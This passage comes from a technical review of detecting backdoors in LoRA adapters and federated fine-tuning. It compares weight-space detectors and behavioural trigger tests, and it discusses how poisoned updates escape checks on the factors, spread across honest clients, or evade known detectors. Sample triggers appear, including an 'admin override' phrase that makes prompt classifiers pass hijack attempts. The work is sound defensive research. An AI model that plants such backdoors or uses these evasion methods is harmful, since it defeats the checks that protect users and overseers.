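At rank 1, R_B and R_A are the lengths of B and A (up to sign). Suppose B is the column (3, 4), which has length 5, and A is the row (0, 2), which has length 2. Then R_B R_Aᵀ is 10. The product BA has rows (0, 6) and (0, 8), and its only non-zero singular value is also 10. For a 4096 × 4096 update at rank 16, this method needs roughly 65,000 times less computation than decomposing the full matrix, ignoring constant factors.

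Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on the Llama, Qwen and Gemma model families. For each family, they calibrated it on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on another 50 of each. In the training data for the poisoned adapters, 1% to 5% of the examples were poisoned. The detector classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

An earlier version of the paper, titled *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, covered only Llama 3.2 3B. It added the four updates together before computing the five statistics, and it classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones correctly. Its worked example lists a largest singular value of 8.5, a concentration of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3, but these figures cannot all be correct. The first two imply that the singular values add up to about 9.2, and the Frobenius norm can never exceed that sum.

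### The best feature depends on the model

In the earlier version, kurtosis and concentration received about 80% of the classifier's total weight, which fits the idea that a backdoor is concentrated in a few directions. But in later experiments, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each of the 20 numbers alone and found that, although some separated the adapters well, the best one differed between Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

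They also compared 2,104 adapters from the three families, this time averaging each of the five statistics over all of an adapter's LoRA matrices. The average cosine similarity was 0.32 for pairs from the same family and −0.15 for pairs from different families. The base model affected these statistics more than the backdoor did, so a defender needs a new set of labelled adapters for each family.

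Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that a feature that perfectly separates backdoored adapters from clean ones on one model can fail on a larger model from the same family. The adapters classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a model. The backdoor makes them call any prompt harmless if it begins with a citation of a certain technical standard. Lelle measured the size of the update to each of an adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much these sizes varied within the adapter.

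| Feature | AUROC, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | AUROC, Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in update size | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Average update size, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 |
| Average update size, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 |
| Average spectral entropy, MLP matrices | 0.917 | 0.658 |

(The MLP matrices belong to the part of each layer that processes every token separately, after attention has combined information from different tokens.)

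The perfect score on the smaller model came from 30 poisoned adapters but only four clean ones. The gap between the two groups was about a third as wide as the spread among the clean adapters, so a few more clean adapters could easily have closed it. On the larger model, adapters that shared a random seed had similar values whether or not they were poisoned. Measured in standard deviations of the clean adapters, the average effect of poisoning was about four on the smaller model and about a quarter on the larger one.

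Lelle's features for spectral concentration had an AUROC of only 0.52–0.64 on the smaller model, and Lelle firmly rejects the idea that a backdoor shows up as one dominant direction. That may be too strong, because the poisoned adapters did have lower entropy in the MLP matrices, which is a sign of concentration. The task may also explain some of the disagreement with Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues. Lelle's adapters all learn to answer with one of two labels, and the backdoor only makes them give one of these labels when they shouldn't. A clean adapter's update could therefore already be quite concentrated, and the backdoor doesn't need to add a new output.

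### Later layers carry more of the signal

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose a layer by comparing several layers and ranks on a separability score. The score averages four measures, each rescaled so that the worst setting they tried gets 0 and the best gets 1.

| Layer | Rank | Separability score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.79 |
| 27 | 16 | 0.74 |
| 21 | 8 | 0.61 |
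| 21 | 32 | 0.75 |

The adapters were much easier to separate in later layers than in early ones, while rank mattered less. Because of the rescaling, the 0.07 for layer 9 means it was near the bottom of the settings tested, not that the adapters could not be separated there.

Lelle found something similar by a different method. While a backdoored adapter for the 28-layer Qwen model was running, Lelle replaced some of its internal values with those from a clean adapter. The trigger normally worked on 73% of the test prompts. Replacing the MLP outputs in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 3%. Replacing the attention values never reduced it below 47%, whichever four neighbouring layers Lelle chose. This comparison used only one clean and one backdoored adapter.

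Both results suggest that backdoors act mainly in the later layers, but Lelle's also raises a problem for the two detectors. PEFTGuard analyses query and value updates, and the spectral detector analyses only attention matrices, so neither covers the MLP, where this backdoor had most of its effect. Poisoning also enlarged the attention matrices, but by only 0.4–1.4% on average, compared with 1.9–2.9% for the MLP matrices.

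The adapters in the layer comparison also seem to have been trained at one layer each, since the paper distinguishes the fine-tuned layer from the others. If the adapters used to test the detector were also confined to layer 21, the detector always examined the only layer that could contain the backdoor, whereas a publisher can train an adapter on every layer.

### Reading the attacker's words

A detector can sometimes reveal what a backdoor does, which tells a downloader more than detection alone. *Watch the Weights* reports that the top singular vectors of the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's weights correspond to newly learnt behaviours. Its method then runs the fine-tuned model and checks whether the model's activations align with any of these vectors.

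Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried to read the attacker's output directly from the weights. Their backdoors made the model produce a word such as "HACKED". They looked for it like this:

1. Take the update to the output matrix of the attention mechanism in layer 21, and find the output direction u₁ that goes with its largest singular value.
2. Compare u₁ with the direction that the model associates with each token in its vocabulary.
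3. List the 20 tokens that match best, and note the position of the first one from the "HACK" family. If there is none, record 21.

The output matrix suits this test because its results are added to the running representation that the model eventually turns into token scores. The query and key matrices only affect which earlier tokens the model attends to, so their directions don't correspond to output words in the same way.

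| Poisoned examples | Average position |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

The attacker's word was often near the top of the list with 5% poisoning but usually missing with 1%. An average of 20.35 could mean that the word came first for about one adapter in 30 and was missing for the rest.

The attacker's word is hard to read from the weights when the attack is weak, because the rest of what the adapter learns can produce larger singular values than the backdoor does. Suppose a recipe assistant's ordinary training produces a direction that favours cooking words, with a singular value of 5. The backdoor produces a separate direction that favours "soup", with a singular value of 2 when 1% of the examples are poisoned, 6 at 3%, and 10 at 5%. At 1%, the top direction shows only cooking words, and "soup" appears in the second direction. At 3% and 5%, "soup"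 appears in the top direction.

An inspector could read the second and third directions too, but they would have more lists to judge and wouldn't know what to look for. The researchers knew to look for "HACKED", which would look odd in almost any adapter. The backdoored film-review adapters in PADBench answer "positive", which clean ones should also answer about half the time, so finding that the top direction favours "positive" would prove nothing. Some payloads, such as subtly bad advice, have no characteristic word.

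### What does perfect accuracy mean?

A detector that correctly classifies all 50 clean adapters in a test could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, even on adapters made in exactly the same way. That rate matters a lot if nearly all uploads are clean.

A larger problem is that the test adapters closely resembled many of the adapters used to train the detector. In the first version of the spectral detector, the 400 clean adapters came from eight groups of public datasets, and the clean test adapters came from four of the same groups. A test adapter for maths problems was therefore probably one of dozens with only small differences. The poisoned adapters were also similar to each other, with two classes of trigger and one simple payload. The tests show that the detector recognises new adapters similar to those it was trained on, but a public site receives adapters for thousands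 of tasks, made with different settings.

In the weakest attacks, with 1% poisoning, the strongest direction in the output matrix rarely points to the payload, but the detector still made no mistakes. It may be using other effects of the backdoor, such as a slight increase in the size of the updates. Like the probe of Tao and colleagues, it may also be using some incidental difference between the clean and malicious training. Testing it on pairs of adapters that differ only in the poisoning would help to show whether it is.

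Harmless triggers would be an even harder test for a detector. A recipe adapter might, for example, give all quantities in grams whenever the user types "metric". Like a backdoored adapter, it has learnt to change its output in response to a rare cue, but the publisher advertises this and users want it. A detector that flags it is recognising triggers in general, so somebody still has to decide which ones are malicious.

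Finally, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about it could try to spread the update over more directions or matrices, perhaps weakening the backdoor. Even an attacker who doesn't do this may make detection harder by using a different trigger. When Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, retested both detectors on unfamiliar attacks, PEFTGuard became less accurate, and the first version of the spectral detector did no better than chance.

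## Do the signatures carry over to new attacks, tasks and models?

Detectors that read an adapter's weights usually cope with new triggers if everything else about the adapters stays the same. They cope much less well with a new base model or an unfamiliar training method. People could make three claims about such detectors, from the weakest to the strongest:

- In one setting, some measurement of the weights separates backdoored adapters from clean ones.
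- In a new setting, the same kind of detector works again once a defender has refitted it to labelled adapters from that setting.
- One detector, trained once, works everywhere.

There is strong evidence that signatures exist in particular settings. Refitting detectors has mostly worked, with two notable failures. No detector has worked in every setting, and the most widely tested ones have all failed in at least one.

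### New triggers

Pitzalis and colleagues designed a detector, Z-PEFT, to recognise attacks that are missing from its training data. It keeps more detail than the spectral detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues but far less than PEFTGuard. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own rows in the query and value matrices. Z-PEFT examines the heads separately:

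1. Take the rows of B that belong to one head, and multiply them by A to get that head's update.
2. Summarise the update's singular values with 16 numbers: the eight largest values, and eight measures of size and spread such as concentration and spectral entropy.
3. Repeat for every head in every layer, using the query update, the value update and the sum of the two.
4. Pass all the numbers to a logistic regression.

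Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers, compared with a billion for PEFTGuard.

Two adapters can have the same singular values for a layer's full update matrix but different singular values for each head. Suppose a layer has two heads, and its update responds to two perpendicular input directions. In adapter X, both heads respond equally to both directions, so each head has singular values (1, 1). In adapter Y, the first head responds only to the first direction and the second head only to the second, so each has singular values (1.41, 0). The full matrices have the same singular values, (1.41, 1.41), but each head's concentration is 0.5 in X and 1 in Y.

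Pitzalis and colleagues trained three detectors on PADBench's news adapters with three of the four trigger types and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar trigger | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard | Spectral detector, first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.366 |
| Rare word | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.445 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.460 |
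| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.602 |

The comparison is probably unfair to PEFTGuard. Its inputs didn't fit in memory, and the researchers stopped its training after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data. Z-PEFT needed only 31 minutes. In the similar test by Sun and colleagues, PEFTGuard was 90–95% accurate. Z-PEFT was 89–97% accurate, with a threshold based on the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set. Z-PEFT's main advantage may therefore be speed.

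Z-PEFT's average AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.87 when its training data contained only one type of trigger. Performance varied widely depending on which triggers were used for training and testing. A detector trained on biblical style scored 0.996 on grammatical structure, but one trained on grammatical structure scored only 0.601 on rare words. Training on three types did no better on average than training on the best single type for each test. But a defender can't know in advance which type that is, so training on several types is still useful.

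### Why did the spectral detector do so badly?

The near-chance scores in the table and the perfect results that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues later reported come from different versions of the detector, so they don't contradict each other. Pitzalis and colleagues describe and cite the first version, which reduces layer 21 to five statistics. The later version uses 20. PADBench contains only query and value updates, so the later version can't run on it in full.

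The first version of the detector was 97% accurate in its original test but failed in the new setting, and unfamiliar triggers aren't the main reason. Even when it was retrained on labelled adapters from the new setting and tested on the same type of trigger, its AUROC was only 0.45 for rare words, 0.41 for grammatical structure and 0.64 for biblical style.

The two tests differed in many ways:

| | Original test | Retest |
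|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 2 7B |
| Available updates | Query, key, value and output | Query and value |
| Layers with adapters | Apparently only layer 21 | All 32 |
| Rank | 16 | Apparently 256 |
| Attacker's output | An odd word such as "HACKED" | A normal answer, "World" |
| Data for clean adapters | Eight groups of datasets | The same news dataset as the backdoored ones |

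Several of these differences could plausibly weaken the signal, although no experiment has varied them one at a time. An adapter that covers all 32 layers can learn a backdoor without changing layer 21 much. Every clean news adapter also has to learn the answer "World". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose rank 16 partly because they expected higher ranks to spread the backdoor over more directions, but they later found little difference between ranks 16 and 32.

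The last row of the table suggests that the detector could have relied on differences in the original test's training data other than the poisoned examples. In the retest, clean and backdoored adapters learnt the same task from the same source and differed mainly in the poisoned examples.

### New tasks and training methods

Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a much more varied collection of Llama 2 7B adapters, covering news, film reviews, question answering and instruction following. They left one kind of adapter out of the training data at a time. For comparison, the last column shows the AUROC on new adapters of each kind when the training data included that kind.

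| Kind of adapter | Left out | Included |
|---|---|---|
| News, biblical style | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| News, rare word | 0.941 | 0.999 |
| News, fixed sentence | 0.936 | 0.983 |
| News, grammatical structure | 0.878 | 0.987 |
| Instructions, "Manchester United", rank 256 | 0.887 | 1.000 |
| Instructions, "SolidGoldMagikarp" | 0.635 | 1.000 |

The last row is the clearest example of a signature that exists but doesn't carry over. Z-PEFT separated the adapters perfectly when it had labelled examples of this attack, but did only a little better than chance without them, even though its training data included other single-word triggers and another attack that produced toxic text.

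These tests provide little evidence about whether the signatures carry over to entirely new tasks. Both instruction datasets come from the same original collection, and the detector had always trained on other news adapters before it was tested on news. Film-review adapters with the same types of trigger may also have remained in the training data.

More varied training data can make a detector worse at a particular task. After training only on "Manchester United" adapters of other ranks, Z-PEFT scored 0.9999 at rank 256, compared with 0.887 after training on the mixed collection. In the same series of tests, it scored at least 0.98 on every unfamiliar rank from 8 to 1024, and 0.96 at rank 2048.

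Z-PEFT also carried over well between ordinary LoRA and three close variants, with AUROCs of 0.99 or higher. But on AdaLoRA its AUROC was 0.26, which means it usually ranked the adapters the wrong way round, as PEFTGuard had. A defender could reverse the scores for AdaLoRA, but would need some labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that this was needed. When Z-PEFT's training included AdaLoRA adapters, its AUROC was 1.000.

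Pitzalis and colleagues found that no single feature drove Z-PEFT's decisions in every case. Concentration and kurtosis mattered most for rare-word triggers, while stable rank mattered most for AdaLoRA. Stable rank, Σσ²/σ₁², estimates how many directions an update effectively uses. No layer or head was consistently the most important, so the detector seems to combine many weak signals, and their usefulness varies between attacks.

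### The right threshold depends on the rank

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a threshold chosen earlier will still work. When measuring accuracy, Pitzalis and colleagues avoided this problem by using the number of backdoored adapters, which a real defender wouldn't know.

Lelle tested thresholds directly at three ranks, using adapters that made Qwen 2.5 1.5B a prompt classifier. The statistic was the variation in update size across an adapter's matrices. It had perfectly separated the main set of 34 adapters. The table gives the statistic's range in units of 0.00001 and the backdoor's success rate after training with 25 poisoned examples.

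| Rank | Backdoor success | Clean adapters | Backdoored adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 |
| 16 | 100% | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 |
| 32 | 100% | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 |

(The ranges at rank 16 come from the main set, whose backdoored adapters had 15–24 poisoned examples.)

A higher rank made the backdoor more reliable up to rank 16, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95–97%. At each rank, the statistic perfectly separates backdoored adapters from clean ones. But a threshold of 10.52, the highest clean value at rank 16, misses every backdoor at rank 8 and flags every clean adapter at rank 32. Pooling adapters of all ranks would reduce the AUROC to about 0.69.

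The adapter's settings file normally states its rank, so a defender can choose a threshold to match, but they would need clean adapters of that rank to set it. They also have to consistently include or omit the scaling factor α/r. Lelle measured BA without it. If α stayed at 16 throughout, including the factor would double the values at rank 8 and halve those at rank 32, so the old threshold would flag everything at rank 8 and nothing at rank 32.

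### New base models

The signatures carry over less well to a new base model than to a new rank. Lelle tested a small Llama model in addition to the two Qwen models, and a different statistic worked on the Llama model.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean / backdoored adapters | 4 / 30 | 4 / 19 | 3 / 3 |
| AUROC, variation in update size | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
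| AUROC, average update size | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |

Refitting a simple statistic didn't work on the 7B model. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70, and the best caught nine of the 19 backdoored adapters without flagging a clean one.

The 7B adapters had fewer poisoned examples, which may explain part of the difference. Twelve of the 19 had ten or fewer, whereas the 1.5B adapters had 15–24. But the larger model learnt the backdoor more easily. With 15 poisoned examples added to 546 ordinary ones, the trigger worked 96% of the time on the 7B model and 31% on the 1.5B model. Those 7B adapters had almost exactly the same average variation in update size as the clean ones, so this statistic did not reveal a very reliable backdoor.

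On the 7B model, the random seed mattered more than the poisoning. Lelle attributes this to the random starting matrices, but the seed also determined the order of the training examples and which ones were poisoned, so the experiment can't isolate the matrices' effect.

Even on the 1.5B model, it's unclear what the statistic detects. One adapter with only three poisoned examples in its training data had a value of 10.6, higher than any clean adapter in the main set, although its backdoor never worked. The attacker made each poisoned example by copying a prompt written to hijack a model, adding the trigger and labelling the copy harmless. The training data therefore contained nearly identical prompts with opposite labels, and learning to tell them apart may require larger updates. A useful control would add mislabelled copies without a consistent trigger.

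The Llama result is encouraging but rests on only six adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would still have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking all three backdoored adapters above all three clean ones. Lelle tried many statistics, which raises the chance that at least one would do this by luck, but they were closely related, which limits the increase.

Detectors that use far more information about each adapter have done better after refitting. PEFTGuard was almost perfect when Sun and colleagues retrained it for each base model, and Z-PEFT had AUROCs of 0.99–1.00 on five base models. Both also had many more labelled adapters to learn from. These results suggest that a backdoor can leave a recognisable pattern even when no simple summary of the update reveals it.

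None of these results shows that one detector works across base models. Pitzalis and colleagues tested Z-PEFT only on base models represented in its training data. The number of features also depends on the number of layers and heads, so a detector built for one model often can't accept adapters from another. The federated probe of Tao and colleagues has the same limitation because it reads individual matrix entries.

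### Does testing behaviour work better?

Lelle also built a test that runs the model instead of reading its weights. It adds each of 21 candidate phrases to known hijack attempts and measures how often the adapter calls the attempts harmless. It then computes the average rate over all the phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. If one of 20 phrases works 80% of the time and the others never work, the average is 4% and the gap is 76 percentage points.

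The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". An RFC is a document that typically describes an internet standard. The test worked perfectly as long as some of the phrases it used cited RFCs. The results below are for the gap on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with thresholds that flag none of the four clean adapters.

| Candidate phrases | AUROC | Backdoors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 21, including the trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
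| Without the exact trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Without any RFC citation | 0.908 | 25 of 30 |

The thresholds also carried over better than those for the weights. Without adjustment, they correctly classified seven Qwen 7B adapters and four Llama adapters. But each group contained only one clean adapter, so this is weak evidence about false alarms. In a later experiment on the original 1.5B model, with a larger set of phrases, a clean adapter had a gap of 3.1 points, above the threshold of 2.5, though its average rate was still low enough to pass.

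The phrases have to share whatever feature of the trigger activates the backdoor, and that feature varies between models. The Qwen 1.5B model responded to almost any RFC citation but much less to citations of other standards. The Llama model, trained on the same data, responded mostly to the opening "per" rather than the RFC part. Its two strongest backdoors worked 85–90% of the time after the phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as meaningless text. The test caught the backdoors, but a defender who had only tried RFC citations beginning with other words might have seen them work much less often.

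A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", was harder to find by accident because unrelated phrases almost never set off the backdoor. Trained into Qwen 1.5B with 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 67–90% of the time, and close variations also worked. When Lelle removed the trigger and its variations from the test, the gaps for three backdoored adapters were 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for a clean one. The average rate did slightly better. It clearly flagged two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third was on the threshold.

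The weights can sometimes reveal adapters that the behavioural test misses. On Qwen 1.5B, the test missed six adapters when it contained no RFC citations, and the variation in update size identified all six. On the 7B model, the weight statistics were too unreliable to do this.

Other behavioural tests may also need recalibration. STRIP, an older method, combines a suspicious input with other text and checks whether the model's answer stays the same, on the assumption that a trigger fixes the answer. But when Lelle compared three clean and three backdoored adapters, the clean ones gave steadier answers, so STRIP's usual score had an AUROC of zero.

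Lelle's test also benefits because the task is simple. The dangerous mistake is to call a hijack attempt harmless, so the defender knows which outputs to count. If the adapter wrote free text, the defender would have to guess what the attacker wants it to write as well as what triggers it.

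## How can malicious training escape inspection of the parameters?

Malicious training can escape inspection because the server inspects the wrong matrices. The server can fix this with little extra computation by checking the product BA instead of A and B separately, and by averaging the clients' products exactly. A better detector helps much less when each client's malicious update barely differs from an honest one. An attacker who knows the detector can also try to make an update look ordinary, and researchers have hardly tested LoRA detectors against such attacks.

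### Two ways to average

Suppose two clients train rank-1 adapters for a 2 × 2 weight matrix. Leaving out the scaling constant, they upload:

B₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ, A₁ = (1, 0)

B₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ, A₂ = (0, 1)

The server can average the two products, or it can average the factors and then multiply them. The results differ:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the products | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1/2 |
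| Product of the averages | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Suppose the two inputs represent questions about films and recipes, and the two outputs represent mentioning a running time and a cooking time. Client 1 has trained the model to give running times for films, and client 2 has trained it to give cooking times for recipes. Averaging the products keeps both behaviors at half strength. Averaging the factors keeps them at quarter strength and adds two behaviors that neither client trained, giving cooking times for films and giving running times for recipes.

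With any number of clients and weights pᵢ that add up to 1, multiplying out the averaged factors gives:

(Σ pᵢBᵢ)(Σ pⱼAⱼ) = Σ pᵢ²BᵢAᵢ + Σ_{i≠j} pᵢpⱼBᵢAⱼ

The last sum contains the cross terms. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (Gupta, Shanker and Sethi, 2026) calls them chimeric because Bᵢ and Aⱼ come from different clients' training. Ten equal clients produce 90 cross terms and ten genuine products, each with a weight of 1/100. A correct average would give each genuine product a weight of 1/10.

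This makes the error sound worse than it usually is. Clients start each round from the same matrices, so BᵢAⱼ often resembles BᵢAᵢ. If B̄ and Ā are the averaged factors, the error can also be written as:

Σ pᵢBᵢAᵢ − B̄Ā = Σ pᵢ(Bᵢ − B̄)(Aᵢ − Ā)

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this. The error is zero if all clients have the same A, so FFA-LoRA, in which clients share a frozen A, avoids it. The error is also small after a short round, when A has hardly changed, and should grow as clients train for longer between uploads.

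Singhal and colleagues measured this error in RoBERTa-large, and it did grow with the amount of local training. It was larger in earlier layers than in later ones, and in query matrices than in value matrices. It also shrank from round to round. *CFLoRA* (2026) states that the error compounds over rounds. These findings could both be true if each round adds a smaller error to the ones already in the model.

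Singhal and colleagues' FedEx-LoRA removes the error by computing the average of the products minus the product of the averages and adding this difference to the frozen weights. In the example, the difference has the rows (1/4, −1/4) and (−1/4, 1/4). Clients continue training from the averaged factors, and the combined model exactly matches the result of averaging the products.

In a test with three clients, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 83.6% on common-sense questions with factor averaging, 86.0% with FedEx-LoRA and 86.4% when trained on all the data in one place. FedEx-LoRA's correction has a rank of up to k × r for k clients, so sending it takes a lot of bandwidth in large federations. Singhal and colleagues suggest sending only its largest directions then, which makes the average approximate again. FedRot-LoRA rotates the clients' factors into better alignment before averaging them. This leaves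 each client's product unchanged and reduces the averaging error, but *FedPA-LoRA* (2026) points out that some error generally remains.

Exact averaging was designed to improve accuracy, but it also helps security because the global update is an average of matrices that the server can inspect one at a time. With factor averaging, a server could approve all ten clients' products without examining any of the 90 cross terms. Each client's influence is also harder to trace, because its factors appear in 19 of the 100 terms.

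### Checking the factors or the product

Many servers check A and B separately instead of inspecting their product. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) describes this as the usual practice in federated LoRA, because separate checks are simpler and scale well. Some detectors use only one factor. Tao and colleagues' probe uses B, while Horus, Zhang and colleagues' method for image classifiers, screens clients using A.

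Separate checks do limit the size of an update. If ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, then:

‖BA‖ ≤ ‖B‖ × ‖A‖

A server that accepts only factors of length 1 or less therefore never accepts a product longer than 1. But this limit doesn't restrict the product's direction. With B = (1, 0)ᵀ, the factors A = (1, 0) and A = (−1, 0) both have length 1. The first makes the model mention running times more often when asked about films, and the second makes it mention them less often. Their products are opposites, but both pass a check on lengths.

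*Low Rank Comes with Low Security* reports an attack called gradient assembly poisoning, which exploits checks that examine the LoRA factors rather than the effect of their product on the model.

The server can close this gap without ever writing out the full product. To compare two clients' updates, it needs their inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries:

⟨B₁A₁, B₂A₂⟩ = tr[(B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ)]

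Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and both matrices in round brackets are only r × r. For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix at rank 8, this takes about half a million multiplications. Building both products and comparing them entry by entry would take about 285 million.

The server can compute the distance and cosine similarity between any two clients' updates from inner products, because the inner product of an update with itself is its squared length. It can then run Multi-Krum or group clients by direction using the true updates. These quantities stay the same when a client rescales or mixes its LoRA factors without changing their product.

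From the second round onwards, the server should examine the client's change to the product, B_kA_k − BA, where A and B are the matrices the server broadcast. This difference is also a product of two thin matrices, one with B_k and −B side by side and the other with A_k stacked on top of A, so its rank is at most 2r. Pitzalis and colleagues use the same factorization to add query and value updates before computing their singular values. Saving computation is therefore a poor reason to check only the factors.

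Checking the product still requires access to each client's upload, which secure aggregation prevents, and a detector that can recognise harmful products. The check also can't help much if every client's product looks normal.

### Poison spread over honest clients

Most of the attacks so far came from a few malicious clients. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, studied a federation in which every client is honest but some of their training data is poisoned. Someone might plant malicious examples in a public or crowd-sourced dataset, and clients who use it would train on them unknowingly. Zhao and colleagues name WildChat as one unverified collection, and it supplied the data for honest clients in several of the experiments above.

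They simulated ten clients that had similar data and fine-tuned Vicuna 7B or Llama 2 7B to answer general-knowledge questions. The clients trained rank-4 adapters for 100 rounds, going through their data once per round. The trigger was either an ordinary word, "Firstly", or an inserted string such as "cf". The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's output when 10% of all training data was poisoned.

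| Dataset | Trigger | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | "Firstly" | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| TriviaQA | Inserted string | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| SimpleQuestions | "Firstly" | 98.5% | 95.2% |
| SimpleQuestions | Inserted string | 98.1% | 92.8% |

When every client had the same share of poisoned examples, 2% was enough for a success rate above 70%, and 6% for about 95%. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

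Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of affected clients while keeping the poison ratio at 10%. The attack's success rate rose from less than 1% with one affected client to more than 60% with four. The ratio probably refers to each affected client's own data. If so, poisoning 4% of all the data through four clients worked about as well as poisoning 2% spread over all ten. Spreading the poison would then make the attack harder to notice without weakening it.

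Lelle found a similar threshold for a single adapter trained in one place, where the backdoor became reliable once about 4% of the examples were poisoned. Lelle warns that the two settings aren't directly comparable.

### Why no client has to stand out

The combined model can learn a backdoor that is barely noticeable in any one client's update, because the poisoned examples push all the affected updates in the same direction, while other differences between the updates partly cancel out.

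Suppose each client's update has a personal part of length 10, which comes from its own data and points in a direction unrelated to any other client's. Affected clients also have a backdoor part of length 1, which points the same way for all of them. All clients share a third part for the task itself, which doesn't affect the comparison. In one affected client's update, the backdoor accounts for about 1% of the squared length of the first two parts. If the server averages the updates of 100 affected clients, the personal parts average to a length of about 10/√100 = 1. The backdoor part keeps its length of 1, so it now accounts for about half of the squared length.

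The distances between clients reveal very little:

| Pair of clients | Squared distance |
|---|---|
| Both clean | 200 |
| One clean, one affected | 201 |
| Both affected | 200 |

Ordinary variation could easily hide a difference of 0.5%. If all the clients are affected, every squared distance is 200, the same as if none were. Rules that look for outliers then can't detect the backdoor, because all the clients share it.

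Zhao and colleagues measure the backdoor's share of the global update with what they call the backdoor signal-to-noise ratio. They estimate the backdoor direction by subtracting the average clean update from the average affected one. The ratio is the squared length of the global update's component along that direction divided by the squared length of the rest. If the global update has length 3 along the backdoor direction and 4 perpendicular to it, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56.

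The ratio rose quickly in early rounds, peaked and then slowly declined. The paper's explanation is that once the model has learnt the backdoor, the poisoned examples produce little error and therefore little gradient, so affected clients' updates start to resemble clean ones. A server that inspects updates only in later rounds might find nothing wrong, although the model already contains the backdoor.

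A server can't use the ratio as a detector because computing it requires knowing which clients are affected. The ratio also peaks when about half the clients are affected and then declines, even though the backdoor doesn't weaken. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to too few clean clients remaining for a reliable comparison.

### Did the defences fail?

The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against dispersed poison, but its results are more mixed. Besides Krum, Zhao and colleagues tested FreqFed, which looks for poisoned updates by analysing their frequency components, and FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates to the real ones and combines them all with a robust rule such as the median.

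Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected, and accuracy fell by 1–2% on average. With FoundationFL, the success rate rose as more clients were affected, much as it did without a defence. All three defences failed once most clients were affected.

Krum keeps only one update per round. With four of the ten clients affected, picking at random would have selected an affected client in about 40% of rounds. The attack's near-zero success suggests that Krum nearly always selected a clean one, so the affected clients did stand out in this experiment. This is presumably because all ten clients drew their data from the same distribution and differed only slightly. In the arithmetic above, this would be like shrinking the personal part from 10 to 1, which makes the squared distances 2 and 3 instead of 200 and 201.

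Real clients would differ more from one another. In Li and colleagues' experiments, mixing medical and maths clients was enough to make the outlier-based rules fail. Dispersed poison among such varied clients would be a harder test, which Zhao and colleagues' main experiments don't include.

They also didn't test a trained probe. The malicious clients that Tao and colleagues' probe caught had trained only on harmful data. Clients with only 2% poisoned data might be much harder to recognise, although the detectors for finished adapters did catch backdoors made with 1–5% poisoned data. A fair test would train the probe on lightly poisoned updates and then apply it to clients with a different trigger.

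### Attackers who know the detector

So far, nobody has been trying to fool the detector. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can look for an update that produces the desired behaviour and still passes. But the changes that make an update less visible may also weaken that behaviour.

The earlier example of a linear classifier shows how variety among honest clients gives an attacker room. Overcoming a 10-point preference for refusing takes an update whose largest singular value is above about 7.1. If honest updates never have a singular value above 5, the server can reject everything above 5, and the attack fails however it is designed. But if some honest clients need a singular value of 9, the server has to accept values up to 9, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

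Language models have many layers and federations have many rounds, so small changes can add up, and no comparable guarantee exists for them.

There is little evidence that attackers face a trade-off when evading detectors that read LoRA weights. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect one but did not test for it. In Sun and colleagues' tests of PEFTGuard, the attacker had to give up much less for moderate evasion than for the strongest evasion.

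A stronger backdoor can be harder to detect in the parameters even when nobody has tried to hide it. The statistic that detected Lelle's unreliable rank-8 backdoors did not detect much more reliable ones on the 7B model.

### Why random noise is a weak test

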